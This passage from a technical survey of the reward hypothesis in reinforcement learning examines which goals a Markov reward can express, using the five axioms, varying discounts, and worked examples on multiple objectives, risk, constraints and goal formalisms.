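A numerical example satisfies the axiom. Let $u(A) = 4$, $u(B) = 2$, $r(t) = 1$ and $\gamma(t) = 0.5$. Then $u(t \cdot A) = 1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ and $u(t \cdot B) = 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Adding $t$ reduces the gap between the two utilities from 2 to 1, as a discount of 0.5 requires. The probabilities in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3, so the left side has a utility of $\tfrac23 \times 3 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac83$ and the right side has a utility of $\tfrac23 \times 2 + \tfrac13 \times 4 = \tfrac83$.

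By the *Markov reward theorem*, a preference relation satisfies the five axioms if and only if there are a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$ for which expected return ranks lotteries as the preferences do. Given such an $r$ and $\gamma$, the fifth axiom holds because $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)u(B)$ both equal $r(t)$, and setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom. A policy's expected return over $n$ steps is the utility of the lottery it produces, so the reward also ranks policies as the goal does. The current version of the paper comes with a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so only the premises remain open to dispute.

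Under the theorem, the designer can multiply all the rewards by a positive number but cannot add a constant, because the preferences cover histories of different lengths. Adding a constant favours the longer ones, as it did in the maze.

### Why the discount has to vary

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one discount factor for every transition. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed with an example that this is too narrow. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. It can drop from a higher path to the next one down but can't climb back. The designer gives each possible walk a utility. The table compares some of these utilities with the values from the best attempt to reproduce them using a fixed discount of 0.9.

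| Walk | Designer's utility | Value with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| start on the middle path, drop at once to the low | 80 | 80 |
| start on the high path, drop to the low as fast as possible | 70 | 70 |
| high path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The last two rows come out in the wrong order. The designer also gives a utility of 70 to walking one step along the middle path before dropping to the low one. Dropping at once is worth 80, so the reward for a step along the middle path has to be $70 - 0.9 \times 80 = -2$, and an endless series of such steps has a value of −20. One step along the high path before the quickest descent has a utility of 60, so the reward for that step is $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, and an endless series has a value of −30. No fixed discount $\gamma$ below 1 corrects the order, because the reward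 for a middle step always exceeds the reward for a high step by $10 - 10\gamma$, which is positive.

A variable discount solves the problem. If a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, the endless walks have values of 50 and 0, as the designer wanted, and the delayed descents still have values of 60 and 70.

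Pitis also proved that for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward function under which the designer's best policy remains optimal and has the right value. But the other policies can be in the wrong order. On the cliff, an agent that always descends at once does the right thing under either scheme, but the fixed discount gives a wrong comparison between two agents that never descend. As with the +1/−1 rewards, this matters when an agent learns imperfectly.

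Pitis derived a recursion of the same form as Bowling and colleagues' from seven axioms: versions of the four for gambles, and three more about plans. In Pitis's version, the multiplier may even exceed 1, provided that the distant future eventually counts for less and less. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced the extra conditions with a single axiom, *memorylessness*. In their framework, outcomes are *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions. Memorylessness requires that what has already happened never changes the ranking of what might come next:

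$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M,$$

where $\tau$ is any past trajectory and $L$ and $M$ are lotteries over ways to continue from its final state.

Memoryless preferences can't always be written as a plain sum of rewards. Suppose someone drinks either wine or water before a concert. The wine is worth 1 and the water 0, but wine halves the enjoyment of whatever follows. A great concert is worth 10 and a decent one 8. The great concert is better after either drink, so the preferences are memoryless. But wine and the great concert come to $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, while water and the decent concert come to 8, so the person prefers the second pair. No plain sum can produce that ranking if it gives wine more reward than water and the great concert more than the decent one. To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which implies that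 one can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity if $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout, and to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ may be any non-negative number. A discount of 0 needs separate treatment because it makes all continuations equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues add an exception to memorylessness for terminal events, where the discount is 0. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) narrows the axiom to the case of a single constant discount.

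### Vacuuming exactly once

The vacuuming goal breaks the fifth axiom. Assume that the robot's observations don't show whether it has already vacuumed. Let $A$ be the history $v$, a single step of vacuuming, and let $B$ be the history $w$, a single step of waiting. $A$ is better than $B$ because the room gets vacuumed once. Adding a vacuuming step before each history reverses this preference, because $vv$ contains two vacuumings and has a utility of 0, while $vw$ contains one and has a utility of 1.

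The axiom would require

$$u(vv) - u(vw) = \gamma(v)\,[u(v) - u(w)],$$

which is $-1 = \gamma(v) \times 1$. The discount would have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range and would also make the probabilities in the axiom meaningless, since their denominator $\gamma(v)+1$ would be 0. A discount can shrink a preference or erase it, but it can't turn it round. The nearest Markov reward gives +1 for vacuuming and then a discount of 0. Under that reward, a robot that has vacuumed once is indifferent between stopping and vacuuming all day.

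The goal can be written as reward if the state includes one more bit, which records whether the robot has already vacuumed. Vacuuming for the first time and vacuuming again are then different transitions, so they can have different rewards.

| Memory bit | Action | Reward | Discount on what follows | Bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | wait | 0 | 1 | off |
| off | vacuum | +1 | 1 | on |
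| on | wait | 0 | 1 | on |
| on | vacuum | −1 | 0 | on |

A robot that vacuums once gets a return of 1, however long it waits before and afterwards, and one that vacuums twice gets $1 - 1 = 0$. The discount of 0 then cancels all later rewards, so further vacuuming makes no difference, as the designer specified. The reversal also disappears, because waiting is better than vacuuming once the bit is on, and putting the first vacuuming in front of both doesn't change that order. A designer who preferred an undiscounted sum would need a memory with three settings (never, once, more than once) and rewards for vacuuming of +1, −1 and 0 respectively.

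Bowling and colleagues suggest a general version of this repair, in which the state includes a *finite-state machine*, a device that has a fixed number of settings and moves between them as events occur. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a similar method, adding fictitious states to accommodate preferences that violate a different consistency axiom. Pitis describes the most general form, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. This guarantees that preferences depend only on the state. But Pitis warns that the new set of states may be infinite, and even too large to list, when the original set was finite. Suppose the designer wants the robot to vacuum exactly as many times as it empties the bins. The state must then record the difference between the two counts, which has no upper limit,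 so a finite-state machine can't keep track of it. The repair works in practice only if the goal depends on a small amount of information about the past.

### Subjective and objective goals

Whether a reward is Markov also depends on whose observations it uses. Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for *subjective goals*, which concern the agent's observations and actions. They then extend it to *objective goals*, which concern what the designer observes. In the second case, the axioms apply to the designer's histories, and the reward depends on the designer's latest observation.

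The vacuuming goal can therefore be written as a reward in one setting but not in the other. If the robot keeps no record of its work but the designer has a log, the log can supply the memory bit. The designer can then compute the reward from the latest entry and send it to the robot. The reward now exists, but the robot may still be unable to earn it reliably. If its observations are always the same and it chooses its actions from the latest observation alone, it will behave the same way before and after the first vacuuming, and will vacuum exactly once only by luck. To act on the goal, the robot needs some memory of its own, even if the designer computes all the rewards.

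The usual interface passes only one number per step from the designer to the agent, which leaves no place for a discount that changes. Bowling and colleagues therefore have the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, so the designer has to remember the running product of discounts. For the vacuuming goal, the product is 1 until the second vacuuming and 0 afterwards, so the designer needs a second bit to store it. They mention sending the reward and the discount separately as a plausible alternative.

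### How reasonable the premises are

The proof assumes that a goal is a preference relation over lotteries of histories, and that this relation satisfies the axioms. Pitis had doubts about the first assumption. If an agent takes a serious risk and nothing goes wrong, it is unclear whether to judge its trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, which retain all the uncertainty, but admits that such preferences would be hard to elicit. Histories are easier to compare. They also include the agent's actions, so a designer can rank a history lower for containing a reckless act, even if it ended well.

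Completeness is the most demanding of the axioms. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed values, such as justice and mercy, that may not be comparable, and Bowling and colleagues mention this difficulty themselves. In their critique of the hypothesis, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask what common currency could measure both walking on the beach and eating breakfast.

A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from a missing preference, though people often describe the options as equally good in both cases. Suppose somebody can't choose between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad. If the two were equally good to them, an extra ten euros a year for one would settle the matter. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that their preference is missing rather than perfectly balanced. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility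 without completeness, in which a utility function respects every preference a person has but also orders pairs about which the person has no preference.

A reward function gives every history a number, so it ranks every pair of histories, including pairs on which the designer has no opinion. A designer who writes one is therefore choosing to impose completeness on the goal, even if the goal lacks it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that the designer should ask whether this is appropriate. Imposing a ranking is sometimes harmless, because a robot has to do something and any choice may be acceptable when the alternatives can't be compared. But the same numbers also determine how the agent trades one outcome off against another in cases the designer never considered.

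Some of the comparisons that completeness requires have no bearing on how an agent should act. After $n$ steps, any two policies have both produced histories of $n$ steps, so ranking them doesn't require comparing histories of different lengths. A designer might have no view on whether a perfect ten minutes is better than a mediocre ten hours, and a reward could still rank every pair of policies correctly. The axioms are therefore necessary for representing the whole preference relation, but slightly stronger than necessary for ranking policies. They also apply to histories that could never occur. Pitis objects to a similar demand in older work on discounting, noting that a chess agent has no reason to rate a game that repeats one pawn move forever, because the rules don't allow it.

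Hamidi and Deacon (2025) raise a more radical objection from biology in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept the theorem but argue that living things don't meet its conditions. Evolution fills different niches with different organisms, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers, so the process as a whole has no complete ranking. They add that an organism's aims, such as keeping its temperature within survivable limits, are constraints to satisfy, and that constraints can violate independence. The first argument is less damaging to the hypothesis than it looks. Completeness concerns the preferences of whoever has the goal, and the lack of a ranking across species may simply mean that evolution has no goal in this sense. The second argument is stronger because it concerns the aims of individual organisms, which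 are much more clearly goals.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues argue that this doesn't refute the hypothesis for human goals, because expressing a goal is different from how someone behaves in pursuing it. For example, a dieter who eats cake has not shown that the goal of losing weight violates any axiom. Pitis similarly argues that although the standard model of discounting describes human behaviour badly, this doesn't invalidate it as a standard of rationality, because people are known to be irrational in regular ways.

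The reply shows that irrational behaviour alone is not a counterexample, but it doesn't show that human goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes goals that people can express rationally. That presumption is hardest to check when choices are the only evidence of the goal. In another of their examples, somebody prefers \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but after 100 days takes the \$100 rather than wait another day. The two decisions rank the same two histories in opposite orders. One decision may be a mistake, or the person's goal may have changed, and the choices don't reveal which. Anybody inferring a reward from them has to decide which choice to count as the error. The distinction between goals and behaviour helps less when people understand the conflict and stand by their choices. If somebody does so in the paradox that the economist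 Maurice Allais devised against the independence axiom, their choices can no longer be explained as a failure to pursue a goal that fits the axioms, and their goal may well violate them.

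## Goals that a scalar Markov reward cannot express

The five axioms determine which goals a Markov reward can express, but they are awkward to apply to a goal stated in words. Abel and colleagues instead fixed an environment, wrote down a concrete task and asked whether any Markov reward could express it.

Abel and colleagues consider the three forms of task in Abel and Herrmann's slides: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may be partial, so the designer, Alice, can leave some pairs unranked. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking if the values of the policies, or the returns of the trajectories, follow her order. For each form, they found a task that no Markov reward expresses.

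### Acting differently in two states

The same small example works for all three. Suppose a robot starts in a north lobby and alternates between it and a south lobby at every step. In each lobby it lights either a red lamp (action 1) or a green one (action 2), and the colour doesn't affect where it goes next. The state records only which lobby the robot is in. The designer wants a different colour in each lobby and doesn't mind which lobby gets which.

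Write $V_{12}$ for the value of showing red in the north and green in the south, and so on. Since the lamps don't affect the robot's movements, every policy visits the lobbies at the same times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of visits is $d_N = 5.26$ for the north and $d_S = 4.74$ for the south. The value of a policy is therefore

$$V_{ij} = d_N\, r(N,i) + d_S\, r(S,j).$$

Adding the values of the two policies that mix colours gives

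$$V_{12} + V_{21} = d_N\,[r(N,1)+r(N,2)] + d_S\,[r(S,1)+r(S,2)] = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

The two mixed policies cannot both beat both single-colour policies, because the left side would then be larger than the right. If the mixed policies tie for best, the single-colour policies must tie with them. For example, a reward of 1 for red in the north and for green in the south gives $V_{12} = 10$ but $V_{21} = 0$, with 5.26 for all red and 4.74 for all green.

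Abel and colleagues add that no other transition probabilities or discount factor would help. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state produces a policy at least as good from every state. Alice must therefore be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the acceptable set. The two mixed policies differ in both lobbies, so every route between them passes through a single-colour policy. "Always move in the same direction" also fails on a grid, because the four acceptable policies differ in every cell.

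This condition excludes many tasks. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of those pairs differ in exactly one state, so a Markov reward can single out at most one pair in ten.

Bowling and colleagues reply that the lamp task violates their fifth axiom. In the south, green is better than red after red in the north, but worse after green in the north. Vacuuming exactly once violated the axiom through the same kind of reversal, and the remedy is the same. If the state also records the last colour shown, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the colour changes. Both acceptable policies then have a value of 9, and the single-colour policies have a value of 0.

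This answers the counterexample only if the designer can choose the state. Abel and colleagues assume that Alice takes the states and actions as given, while Bowling and colleagues let the designer keep records of her own. The lamp task therefore shows that some goals cannot be expressed by a reward on the existing states, but it does not rule out that every goal can be expressed by a reward on some suitable set of states.

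A looser standard also helps with some tasks. Suppose the designer accepts anything except green in both lobbies. No reward can make the other three policies equally good and better than all green, because the value of all green, $V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21} - V_{11}$, would then equal their common value. But if acceptable policies only have to beat unacceptable ones, a reward of 1 for every red lamp is enough. The acceptable policies have values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and all green has a value of 0. However, this reward also ranks the acceptable policies against each other, which the designer did not ask for.

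### A state that the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample has a state the agent can't reach. Suppose the lobby robot can't get onto the roof, and its designer accepts only policies that would show red there. Two policies that differ only on the roof produce the same events, so they have the same value from the starting state under any reward.

Bowling and colleagues answer that such a preference isn't a goal in their sense. They derive preferences between policies from preferences between the histories the policies produce, and these two policies produce identical histories. The answer is reasonable if the roof is out of reach. If the designer worries that somebody may carry the robot up there, the designer has described the environment wrongly. If the environment included a small chance of reaching the roof, the designer could use a reward to distinguish the two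 policies.

### How Abel and colleagues tested random tasks

To find out whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues needed a way to decide if a given task is expressible. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The calculation takes polynomial time provided that rewards can take any value. For policy rankings, the problem becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1.

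They ran this test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, because real tasks tend to have some structure. The experiment therefore shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, but it does not show whether they are common among useful ones.

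In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. Its moves slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring cell and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from the linear program's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies close to the accepted ones but not identical. The comparison favours the linear program's reward, because Alice had to know the acceptable policies before the program could compute it.

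Some tasks can also be expressed with a different reward in each of two environments, but not with the same reward in both. In Abel and colleagues' example, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it to the other state in the first environment, and these effects are swapped in the second. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, the first environment requires a higher reward for the first state, and the second environment requires a higher reward for the second state. The conflict disappears if rewards can also depend on the action, because the designer can then reward the right action in each state.

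### Several objectives at once

Many goals combine objectives that pull in different directions. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Each objective can have its own reward function $R_i$, which gives a policy a value $J_i$, and some rule must then turn these values into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighting:

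$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a).$$

The proof again uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If the ranking depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, then policies that agree on all of these must tie, so they must have the same value under the single reward. A linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the $J_i$. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under similar conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

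Suppose the taxi's designer has a *lexicographic* goal, putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. One policy scores 0.999 for safety and 0 for speed, and another scores 0.998 and 1. The designer prefers the safer policy, but a weighted sum with a weight of 0.01 on speed favours the faster one. A weight of 0.0001 corrects this pair, but random policies can have safety scores that are closer still, so every positive weight gets some pair wrong. A weight of 0 leaves ties unbroken. The failure is mild, because if the designer cared only about deterministic policies, there would be finitely many differences in safety score, and a small enough weight would get every comparison right. It occurs because the goal violates continuity, the axiom that requires a break-even point between better and worse outcomes.

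*Worst-case* goals are a more serious problem for scalar rewards. Suppose a robot serves two floors, and the designer judges a policy by whichever floor does worse. Serving only the first floor gives values of 10 and 0, serving only the second gives 0 and 10, and choosing a floor by coin toss at each step gives 5 and 5. The designer ranks the coin-tossing policy highest. But any weighted sum of the two floors' values gives that policy the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can't rank above both.

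Enlarging the state helps only if the designer cares about what each floor actually receives. The state can then include a running total for each floor, and the reward can depend on the smaller total. But Skalse and Abate define the goal by the worse of two *expected* returns. On that definition, a robot that tosses one coin in the morning and spends the whole day on the winning floor is perfectly fair, and no amount of extra memory lets a reward express the goal. Serving only one floor scores 0 whichever floor it is, yet an even mixture of the two scores 5, which violates independence. Somebody who draws lots for a single donated kidney has much the same preference, and most people would call that fair, although a defender of the hypothesis can call the preference irrational.

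A scalar Markov reward can also fail to combine objectives with different time scales. According to Skalse and Abate, Silviu Pitis and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding up objectives with different discount factors may require behaviour that changes over time. For example, suppose taste has a discount factor of 0.5 and health one of 0.9, and each meal offers either 3 units of taste or 2 of health. At the first meal, taste is worth more. Seen from the start, the second meal offers 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units of taste or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 of health, so health is worth more. A reward that depends only on the existing states can't favour taste at the first meal and health at the second, but one that also depends on the time can.

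Keeping the rewards separate makes some of these goals expressible. In 2022, Shuwa Miura studied tasks in which a policy is acceptable if each of several returns reaches a threshold, and proved that such thresholds can express strictly more sets of policies than one Markov reward can. In the lamp task, for example, one reward could count red lamps and another green ones, with a discounted total of at least 4 required for each. The mixed policies have totals of 5.26 and 4.74 and pass, while a single-colour policy has a total of 0 for one colour and fails. These thresholds still don't capture the task exactly, because a robot that picks each colour by tossing a coin would also pass.

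### Risk

An agent that maximises the average return prefers a gamble with an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5, to a guaranteed return of 5. Skalse and Abate give this as an example of a choice many designers would reject. A utility that rises more slowly than the return, like Bernoulli's, can reverse this preference. If utility is the square root of the return, the guaranteed option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66.

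For a single gamble, a designer can achieve the same thing by lowering the reward for winning from 11 to 9. This can fail when returns accumulate. Suppose each delivery has a return of 4, with no discounting. Under the square root, the first delivery adds 2 to the utility and the second adds only 0.83, but a Markov reward must be the same for both if the state and action are the same. Skalse and Abate proved a more general result. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both rewards produce the same attitudes to risk.

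The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. But in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the history, so a reward can reproduce any utility function. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would be wrong in a different environment.

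A more practical answer is to add the accumulated reward to the state, like the running count of cans. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), develops this idea under the name stock augmentation. Abel and Ho note that it allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. For example, a robot that should collect between 8 and 12 cans a day can search until its running count reaches 8 and then wait. However, adding the total makes the state space larger. A robot that collects up to two cans per step can have any of 201 totals after 100 steps.

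Adding a running total of rewards to the state is enough when the designer ranks policies by the expected value of some function of the return. Some risk-averse goals aren't of this kind. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores $1.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1, but the agent can only do this if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by enlarging the state.

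The larger state lets a reward make the opposite-choice policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce everything a variance penalty implies. Under the same penalty, a certain 2 is better than a certain 1, but an even chance of 2 or nothing scores $1 - 3 = -2$, while an even chance of 1 or nothing scores −0.25. The designer would therefore prefer the smaller prize in the gamble, and here the reply that the preference is irrational seems right.

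It is less convincing for the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite as the classic conflict between independence and attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. But the second choice is just the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, and no utility function allows both preferences. The preferences become consistent if the state records that the person turned down a certain million, so that winning nothing after refusing it can count as worse than simply winning nothing. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any preference can satisfy the axioms, and the hypothesis becomes as empty as it was with the +1/−1 rewards.

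### Constraints

Designers often want as much of one thing as possible while keeping another within a limit. In a *constrained MDP*, which formalises this goal, the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward, subject to limits on the expected sums of others. According to Bowling and colleagues, Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2020 that these problems challenge the reward hypothesis because they generally cannot be solved by combining the objective and constraints into a single reward.

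For example, a delivery robot might choose between a fast route, with 10 parcels and 2 disturbances a day, and a slow one, with 6 parcels and no disturbances. Its designer allows at most one disturbance a day on average. The best policy within this limit takes each route half the time, averaging 8 parcels and one disturbance a day. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ parcels per disturbance, the fast route scores $10 - 2\lambda$ and the slow one 6. The robot then always takes the fast route if $\lambda$ is below 2 and the slow one if it is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of routes has the same score, so the reward does not favor the mixtures that stay within the limit.

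Bowling and colleagues respond that such a goal breaks the rules of rational preference. They demonstrate this in a two-step environment where the agent moves left or right, and the delivery robot shows the same reversal. The designer prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. If each route is mixed with an equal chance of staying at the base all day, the slow mixture averages 3 parcels and no disturbances, while the fast mixture averages 5 parcels and one disturbance. The fast mixture is within the limit, so the designer now prefers it, and this reversal violates independence. The goal also violates continuity. Staying at the base is better than the fast route and worse than the slow one, but no mixture of the two routes is exactly as good as staying at the base, because mixtures with too much of the fast route exceed the limit and all the others deliver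 at least 6 parcels.

This reply has some merit. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the fast route and the base, and it comes up for the fast route. The expected number of disturbances that day is now two, and a designer who applied the limit again would cancel the plan that looked best before the toss. But people often set limits on averages, such as for noise or emissions, and often do so because they can't say how much output one more unit would be worth. They would need that information to set a penalty. If the limit applies to every single day instead, the difficulty is smaller, because the state can include a count of the day's disturbances and the reward can depend on whether the count has exceeded the limit.

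### What the agent could have done

An agent can follow the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call goals like this *modal*, because they concern what is possible rather than what happens. They define a modal reward as a function $R(s, a, \tau)$ of the state, the action and the environment's transition function $\tau$, which determines where the agent could go.

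Suppose some doors in the office lock behind the robot. In a particular building, the designer can list the rooms that have no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. This penalty is an ordinary Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate proved that one exists for every modal goal in every given environment. They also proved that no single Markov reward works in all environments, unless the goal only appears to depend on what is possible. If someone changes a lock, for example, the list is out of date even though the goal hasn't changed.

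Adding a map of the locks to the state would make the reward work in any building, but someone would have to supply the map. Skalse and Abate object that requiring the designer to know the environment in advance defeats much of the point of reinforcement learning, which is to pursue a goal in an unknown environment. The axioms don't resolve this objection, because Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over what happened, and two identical histories can differ in what else was possible.

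Skalse and Abate use the example of an agent that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world to explain why a designer might care about possibilities that never come about. If the simulation underestimates some risks, an agent that has learned to avoid states where harm is close will be safer than one that has only learned to avoid the harm itself. On this view, many modal goals are means to an ordinary goal, and a designer might not need them if they could accurately describe the uncertainty about the environment, which few designers can do.

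### One number or several

*Reward is enough* defends the single number by saying it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this, arguing that most interesting decisions involve conflicting objectives and that a linear weighting rules out some of the best compromises. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two is at least as good as the third on both objectives, but with any weights one of them scores at least 5 times the sum of the weights, while the third scores 4 times. This example considers only fixed routes. Choosing between the first two by coin toss would average (5, 5), but a designer who wants a decent result on both objectives on every trip would still prefer the third.

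Both sides claim to have the more general theory. David Silver and his colleagues wrote that a solution to the general problem of maximising a cumulative scalar reward also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards. They are formally right, but a list of rewards doesn't determine what an agent should do. The agent also needs a rule for choosing between, for example, a safer policy and a faster one. If that rule satisfies the axioms and the state holds enough information, a single reward can replace the list. If the rule violates the axioms, the list can express more, and the designer has to defend the violation.

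Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single objective, even if some brain region does convert everything to a common scale. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the relative value of food and drink changes with hunger and thirst. But a scalar reward can capture this change if the state includes hunger and thirst, because food can then give more reward when the animal is hungry.

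Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has only received a total has to learn again. Learning separately also lets an agent report which trade-off it made, so that a person can review and adjust it. The agent can also defer to people when it meets a trade-off that nobody anticipated. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. These arguments suggest that several rewards may be easier to write and correct than one, but they don't show that a scalar reward for the right behaviour doesn't exist.

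### Incomparable values and thresholds

Values that can't be compared violate completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take up Chang's point that two things can be compared only in some particular respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater.

How much incomparable values damage the reward hypothesis depends on what it means to express a goal. Bowling and colleagues require a reward to match the whole preference relation, so no reward qualifies if even one comparison is missing. Abel and colleagues allow Alice's ranking to be partial. The reward only has to respect the comparisons she makes and can order the remaining pairs in any way, so incomparable values are no barrier under this definition. But the reward does not record which comparisons she made and which she left open, and an agent needs that information if it should ask for guidance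 when values conflict.

Hamidi and Deacon object that an organism's aims are constraints to satisfy, but a Markov reward can express their example of keeping an animal's temperature within survivable limits. The reward is 1 for each moment within the limits and 0 otherwise. If several drives must be satisfied at once, the reward can be 1 only when they all are. Thresholds become a problem when they apply to a probability or an average, as with the delivery robot's disturbances. For example, someone might want at least an even chance of success and be indifferent to anything higher. A reward for success can't express that goal, because it always makes a 90% chance better than a 50% one. Hamidi and Deacon would need to show that organisms have thresholds of this kind, and temperature regulation isn't an example.

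### Comparing languages for goals

Since a Markov reward can't express every goal, researchers have proposed many alternatives. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them. They counted one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it could produce every ranking of policies that the other could, and they determined whether this held for each of the 289 ordered pairs. They considered only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone, and they kept the discount the same for all transitions.

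No practical method came out on top. Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that the other four can't:

- *Reward machines* add a finite memory to a Markov reward.
- *Limit average reward* scores a policy by its average reward per step in the long run.
- *Linear temporal logic* states a condition, such as "never press the button", and scores a policy by its probability of meeting it.
- *Regularised reinforcement learning* adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, so it can favour varied behaviour.
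- *Outer nonlinear Markov rewards* apply a function to the expected return, so they can express a threshold such as "at least an even chance".

Suppose a temporal logic condition requires a robot never to press a button that it passes at every step. A robot that never presses the button meets the condition with certainty. If it instead presses with a probability of one in a million at each step, it will almost surely press eventually, so its probability of meeting the condition drops from 1 to 0. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this drop, because such a tiny change in policy can only produce a tiny change in value. Each trajectory either meets a temporal logic condition or doesn't, so in an environment without chance, such a condition can't rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best. Limit average reward ignores anything that happens only in the early steps, so it can't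 distinguish a robot that breaks a vase on its first day from one that doesn't.

Subramani and colleagues also found that the goals a function can express depend on whether it applies to the return of each trajectory, which covers risk aversion, or to the average return over trajectories, which covers thresholds on averages and the worse-off floor. Some of the most expressive formalisms are impractical. One may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 48 reward functions for an environment with four states and three actions. Subramani and colleagues did not assess which formalisms are tractable, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are not.

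Abel and Ho (2026) compare goal languages by their form, which determines how an agent can calculate with a language, and their meaning, which is the set of preferences a language can express. Their main test of form is whether the language supports dynamic programming, in which an agent computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow, as in the Bellman equation. The table shows some of the languages they compare.

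| Goal language | Dynamic programming | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | yes | baseline |
| Average reward | yes | greater |
| Risk-sensitive | yes | greater |
| Constrained | yes | greater |
| Distributional (tracks the whole spread of returns) | yes | same |
| Lexicographic | no | greater |
| Satisficing (aims for "good enough") | unknown | greater |
| Temporal logic | yes | greater |

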